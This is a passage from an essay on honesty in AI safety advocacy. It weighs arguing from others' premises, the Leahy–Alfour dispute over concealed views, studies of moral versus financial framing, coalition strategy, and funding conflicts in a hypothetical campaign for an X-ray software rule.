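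The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman developed the idea further. His *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) answers the objections that such arguments are insincere, that they are a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders have no authority to interpret other people's beliefs. His earlier essay *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) treats sincerity and candour as separate concepts. Conjecture as Rawls describes it requires an advocate to be both sincere and candid, which in everyday terms means believing what they say and volunteering what the listener would want to know.

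A safety advocate could meet Rawls's conditions by telling a senator, "I support this rule because untested software will miss tumours. You care more about exports, and I think it would help those too." This doesn't seem deceptive, because the senator knows what the advocate wants and why, and can judge the export argument separately.

This defence covers only part of the pro-industry argument, however. The argument combines a value (growth is worth having) with a prediction (the rule will produce growth). An advocate can appeal to the senator's value without sharing it, but the senator is relying on the advocate for the prediction. An advocate who doubts the prediction therefore can't justify making it by saying that they are arguing from the senator's point of view. Given the mixed evidence from other regulated industries, an honest advocate will often have to say only that a rule might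 help some companies.

Politicians have tried open conjecture. In 2015 Senator Bernie Sanders told an audience at Liberty University, an evangelical institution, that Christians should see income inequality as one of the great moral issues of the time. He quoted the New Testament but presented himself as a secular Jew. The philosopher Baldwin Wong uses this speech as an example in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* (2018), which argues that politicians can reason honestly from other people's premises if they disclose their own beliefs and aims and are willing to change their minds.

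Clayton and Stevens, the political philosophers Wong was answering, reply that a speaker can meet both conditions and still seem disingenuous. Listeners may suspect bias or arrogance, or doubt that an outsider knows enough about their faith, and admitting disbelief can make this worse. Clayton and Stevens would rather leave the persuading to people who share the listeners' faith.

In AI policy, the equivalent would be to have an insurer or a software executive make the business case. They know the market and sincerely want it to grow, but they are also the people most likely to profit from that growth. Using them to avoid appearing insincere can therefore introduce a conflict of interest. A safety advocate with no money at stake may be less persuasive on business matters but has less reason to slant the facts.

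### Is it lying to leave out what you really want?

Many advocates borrow arguments without saying so, giving the reasons most likely to work and leaving out the rest. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, attacked this habit in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*.

Leahy and Alfour criticized people in AI safety who privately thought the world should stop working towards artificial general intelligence, AI that could do nearly anything a person can. In public, these people supported responsible scaling policies, which are company safety rules like Anthropic's. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because hiding a belief "predictably leads people to believe false things". They said the lying was for personal gain, since those who did it hoped to keep their influence.

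They also had a practical objection. When politicians asked about a halt, Leahy and Alfour found that people dismissed them as a minority even within AI safety. Each person who kept quiet made the position look more extreme, which made it harder for the next person to state. Leahy and Alfour wanted funders and company leaders to state their beliefs publicly, even if they lost some influence by doing so.

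The essay drew many objections. One reply to Leahy and Alfour on the EA Forum gave the example of someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That isn't dishonest unless the person hides the preference for $20. Another commenter pointed out that people can campaign for fewer nuclear weapons without adding each time that world peace would be better still.

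Some of the people accused may have had nothing to hide. One commenter guessed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 35%, that an American order to pause the training of larger models would reduce it to 25%, and that a good regulator enforcing something like the scaling policies would reduce it to 5%. The numbers are rough, but someone who believes them is stating a real preference when they support the scaling policies. Paul Christiano, whom the essay accused of the "loudest silence", replied that he often said the risk would be lower if countries could agree to build AI later and more slowly.

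Alfour's *On Lies and Liars* defines a lie too broadly, as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or the speaker's beliefs. Everybody leaves things out, and one commenter noted that by this standard he would be lying whenever he failed to mention that he takes iron supplements. Alfour accepts that people can then lie by accident, and that some lies are justified. The definition may be a good way to find out who is causing confusion, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone of cowardice.

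A commenter who had interviewed people in AI policy while assessing a grant suggested a better rule. Many of the interviewees argued for regulation by saying that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, though they probably worried more about AI taking over. The commenter did not consider this a lie, since the interviewees believed in both dangers. They would be lying if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they believed.

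Even this rule is hard to apply. At a Senate hearing, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, was asked about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and how soon they might matter. He said he didn't know, then recommended outside tests and controls on computing power. Some readers of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* on LessWrong thought he was avoiding the subject, while another thought he was expressing uncertainty about timing. The question was long and its last part was about speed, so his answer is weak evidence of dishonesty, although if he thought the danger was real, he could have said so in one sentence.

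An advocate who makes a growth argument but says openly that it isn't their own reason for supporting regulation passes even Leahy and Alfour's test, because nobody is misled about what the advocate thinks. But that explanation tends to get lost, since a senator may repeat the argument without it and a slogan is too short to include it. The practical objection also still applies. If every safety group leads with growth, legislators may reasonably conclude that nobody thinks the protection is worth paying for, even though no one has told them anything false.

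People who work in government tend to be more forgiving. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a former Conjecture employee agrees that when people don't state their beliefs, it becomes harder for everyone else to be honest, but she thinks the accusations of lying and cowardice are inaccurate. She once largely agreed with the essay, but softened her view after moving to Washington. Alfour has not softened, and argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and that policy groups worry about persuasion and respectability when they should simply be telling people.

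Advocates can also be open about their views without disclosing their affiliations. Around the time of the 2023 essay, a campaign called Control AI was attacking responsible scaling policies. As late as 18 October, its website did not name its director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. The campaign later added his name and his link to the company. Nobody had reason to doubt his sincerity, but people deciding how much weight to give the campaign would have wanted to know about the connection.

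### What happens to people who hear the business reason

No experiment has followed legislators for years to see whether growth arguments change their standards. The closest evidence comes from psychology research on car-sharing and job advertisements.

Cardiff University's *Environmental behaviour* (2012) describes two experiments led by the psychologist Greg Maio. In the first, 80 students read about car-sharing. One group read that it saves money, another that it is good for the environment, and a control group read neither reason. The researchers then asked the students to throw away an information sheet in a room with a general waste bin and a recycling box. Students who had read the environmental reasons recycled significantly more than the control group, while those who had read the financial reasons recycled no more than the control group.

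The second experiment, with 50 students, added a group who read both the moral and the financial reasons, and they too recycled no more than the control group. This is the most awkward result for advocates who describe a rule as both safe and profitable, because it suggests that the financial argument can cancel the benefit of the moral one.

In these experiments, financial reasons did not increase recycling, but they did not push it below the control group's level either. People sometimes overstate this result by saying that financial reasons reduce recycling, and Cardiff University itself wrote that they can "inhibit" other green behaviour. The second experiment was also very small. If its four groups were equal in size, each had 12 or 13 people, so one student's choice of bin would change a group's recycling rate by about eight percentage points.

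Later research is mixed. *Influence of Appeal Type and Message Framing on Residents' Intent* found that environmental appeals increased people's intention to sort their waste more than monetary incentives did. But De Dominicis, Schultz and Bonaiuto (2017), in *Protecting the Environment for Self-interested Reasons*, argue that self-interest can also lead to green behaviour. A much larger German study of spillover, with 10,670 participants, compared praise for climate action with condemnation of inaction, so it can't settle the question about money (Köbrich León, Picard and Schobin, 2024).

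The research on diversity has bigger samples and concerns how people react when an organisation justifies a moral commitment by saying it is profitable. *The business case for diversity backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2023) compared two justifications companies give for hiring a diverse workforce. The business case is that diversity improves performance, and the fairness case is that it is the right thing to do. More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies used the business case, according to London Business School's *The business case for diversity is backfiring*. In five experiments, participants read different justifications and reported how much they would expect to belong at the company.

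| Participants | Finding |
|---|---|
| 151 LGBTQ+ professionals | Expected to belong less after reading the business case than the fairness case, and found the company less attractive |
| 371 job seekers in science and technology | The same result among women, but not among men |
| 509 women in science and technology | The same result, apparently because the business case made them feel that their identity was under threat |
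| 480 African American students | Expected to belong less after the business case than after either the fairness case or a control text |
| 1,019 people, including white participants | The effect on African Americans appeared again, with only a minimal difference between the texts |

The average effect was moderate. According to Wellable, which sells workplace wellness programmes, the business case reduced the expected sense of belonging by 11% and increased worry about stereotyping by 16%, compared with the fairness case.

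The fairness case also lowered the sense of belonging among women in science and technology compared with the control text, as The College Fix's *The business case for diversity turns off minorities, London Business School finds* reports. In *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*, Georgeac and Rattan conclude that it is best to give no justification for diversity.

Neither set of experiments measured drift. The recycling studies come closer, because they tested whether a reason for one action affects a different action later. At most they suggest that growth arguments would fail to make legislators care more about safety, not that they would make legislators care less, which would have to be true for the framing claim to hold. The delay was also only minutes, and throwing away a sheet of paper is an easier decision than voting on a bill with lobbyists on both sides.

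The diversity experiments are about the people a policy is supposed to help. If the results carry over to safety rules at all, patients may trust a rule less after hearing that its purpose is to sell more software. That would be a real harm, but it could occur even if every legislator's standards stayed the same.

Researchers could test for drift directly and fairly cheaply. They could have several hundred legislative staff read about the X-ray rule, randomly assigning each to see reasons about patients, reasons about growth, both, or neither, and then ask whether they support a second rule that protects patients but costs companies money. If drift is real, staff who read only about growth should support the second rule less than staff who read no reasons. Asking them again a year later would show whether the effect lasts.

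### Coalitions with industry, and coalitions against it

The best argument for the pro-industry framing is that laws need majorities. As the commenter who had interviewed policy workers noted in reply to Leahy and Alfour, congressional staff hear more proposals than they can study, so they judge a bill partly by who supports it. A bill backed by hospitals, insurers and some software companies looks safer to support than one backed only by safety groups. These allies can all support the same test without agreeing on why it matters.

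A weaker law that passes may also protect more people than a stricter one that a governor vetoes. And the claim that regulation helps businesses grow may be true, as it was for Los Angeles restaurants with an A for hygiene. Legislators are entitled to know how a rule will affect local businesses, so an advocate who suppressed good evidence of a benefit would leave them less informed.

Whether this outweighs the risk of drift depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose the X-ray rule would prevent 30 injuries a year, and mentioning growth raises its chance of passing from 30% to 60%. Mentioning growth would then prevent nine more injuries a year on average. Suppose also that a later rule, which would hurt sales, could prevent 100 injuries a year and has a 20% chance of passing. If the earlier talk of growth cut that chance to 11%, it would lead to nine more injuries a year on average, cancelling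 the gain. A drop of that size seems possible but far from certain, and the benefit of the first rule would arrive sooner.

The AI Now Institute thinks advocates should stop competing over who can promise more progress. In a 2025 plan for its movement, it describes AI as "a fight about power, not progress". It argues that the case for large-scale AI rests on growth projections based on unfounded assumptions, and that firms have offered little proof that data centres benefit the towns that host them. An advocate who promises growth therefore lends credibility to a weak industry claim.

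AI Now also thinks technical talk of bias and existential risk is too remote from most people's lives. It would start with harms people can see, such as higher electricity bills, the water that data centres use, and software that uses personal data to set prices and wages. It calls for worker organising, a "zero-trust" approach to AI policy, closer links between experts and campaigners, and public projects that don't put AI at the centre.

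This strategy also needs a coalition, and AI Now can point to examples. Local campaigns led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. Both free-market and progressive groups have criticised tax breaks for data centres. So advocates of regulation can find allies without promising to help the industry, at least on issues that directly burden voters.

It is less clear that this would work for the dangers that frontier developers are supposed to test for. A town that objects to its electricity bill has no particular reason to care whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer could satisfy the town by building its own power station. AI Now would probably answer that a weaker industry is easier to regulate on every subject. That is plausible, but a developer that loses one site can build elsewhere.

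Arguing about power can cause drift as well. Someone who spends years attacking large companies may come to judge each rule by how much it hurts those companies. They might oppose a test for X-ray software that would save lives because the biggest manufacturer could pass it most easily. Advocates on either side would do better to start by stating the protection they want, then treat the effect on companies as a drawback or benefit of getting it.

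### Five questions to ask an advocate

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between ordinary persuasion and an ethical conflict. An advocacy group with an annual budget of $2 million campaigns for the X-ray rule. It tells legislators that testing will protect patients and increase sales, and cites a trial in which hospitals bought 20% more software once they could see test results.

Suppose the group gets $1.2 million of its budget either from a foundation with no AI investments or from a company that makes X-ray software. The company's software already passes the test, and the company expects the rule to raise its profits by $15 million a year, mainly by forcing weaker competitors out of the market. The group's staff and arguments are the same in both cases.

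| Question | Foundation's money | Software company's money |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Probably, though one trial is thin evidence | The same |
| Would the group back the rule if it shrank the industry? | Yes, and it could afford to | Its director says yes, but it might lose the grant |
| Who pays? | A donor with nothing to gain from sales | A donor with $15 million a year to gain |
| Is that disclosed? | No, because the foundation asked to stay anonymous | Yes, in every letter to legislators |
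| Who decides when growth and safety collide? | A board of doctors and patients | The same board plus two of the company's employees |

Who funds the group doesn't affect whether the growth claim is true. The hospitals in the trial volunteered, so they were probably keener on testing than most, and the group should tell legislators this regardless of who its donor is. If the group knew the 20% figure was wrong and used it anyway, being funded by a foundation with no conflict of interest would not excuse it.

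Asking whether the group would still back the rule if it shrank the industry tests the group's sincerity, but a promise is weak evidence. It is better evidence if the group has ever supported a rule that cost companies money. The group also needs to be asked whether it would back a rule that reduced its donor's own sales. The software company might happily support a rule that shrank the industry, because it would take over its competitors' customers, but it would be much less happy with a rule that its own product failed to meet.

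A trade association can fairly answer no to this question, because everyone knows its job is to help its members. The same answer would be serious from a group that asks the public to trust it on safety, and the group should disclose it without being asked.

The group funded by the foundation does worse on disclosure. The foundation has no bad motive, but legislators can't know that while it stays anonymous. They might reasonably suspect that the money comes from a software company and discount an argument that deserves consideration. The group could fix this by naming the foundation, or by turning down the grant if the foundation refused to be named.

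The group funded by the company has been open about the funding, but it still has a conflict of interest. The conflict matters most when a proposed change would be good for patients and bad for the donor. Suppose a legislator wants companies to have their software tested again after every major update. This would catch new faults, but it would cost the company $4 million a year and delay its products. The group's board has to take a position the same month its grant comes up for renewal, and two board members work for the company.

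If the board opposed retesting to keep the grant, it would betray the patients it claims to represent. It might also oppose retesting for a respectable reason, such as a shortage of laboratories, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason it had. The group could take the company's employees off the board and ask for several years' money in advance. It could also cap the company's grant at $200,000 of the group's $2 million budget, so that losing the grant would cost it 10% of that budget instead of 60%.

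The group could drift toward the industry's interests even though a foundation funds it. Suppose the staff measure their success by how many hospitals buy tested software, because that number is easy to put in an annual report. After three years, they might oppose retesting because it would slow purchases, even if no donor asked them to. Asking the final question would reveal this if it covered what the board counts as success, as well as who sits on it.

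Either version of the group could reduce the risk by publishing, before its campaign begins, at least one rule it would support even though companies would lose money. Retesting is the obvious choice for the X-ray campaign. Legislators could then hold the group to its promise, and its staff would have to keep arguing for safety on grounds other than growth.
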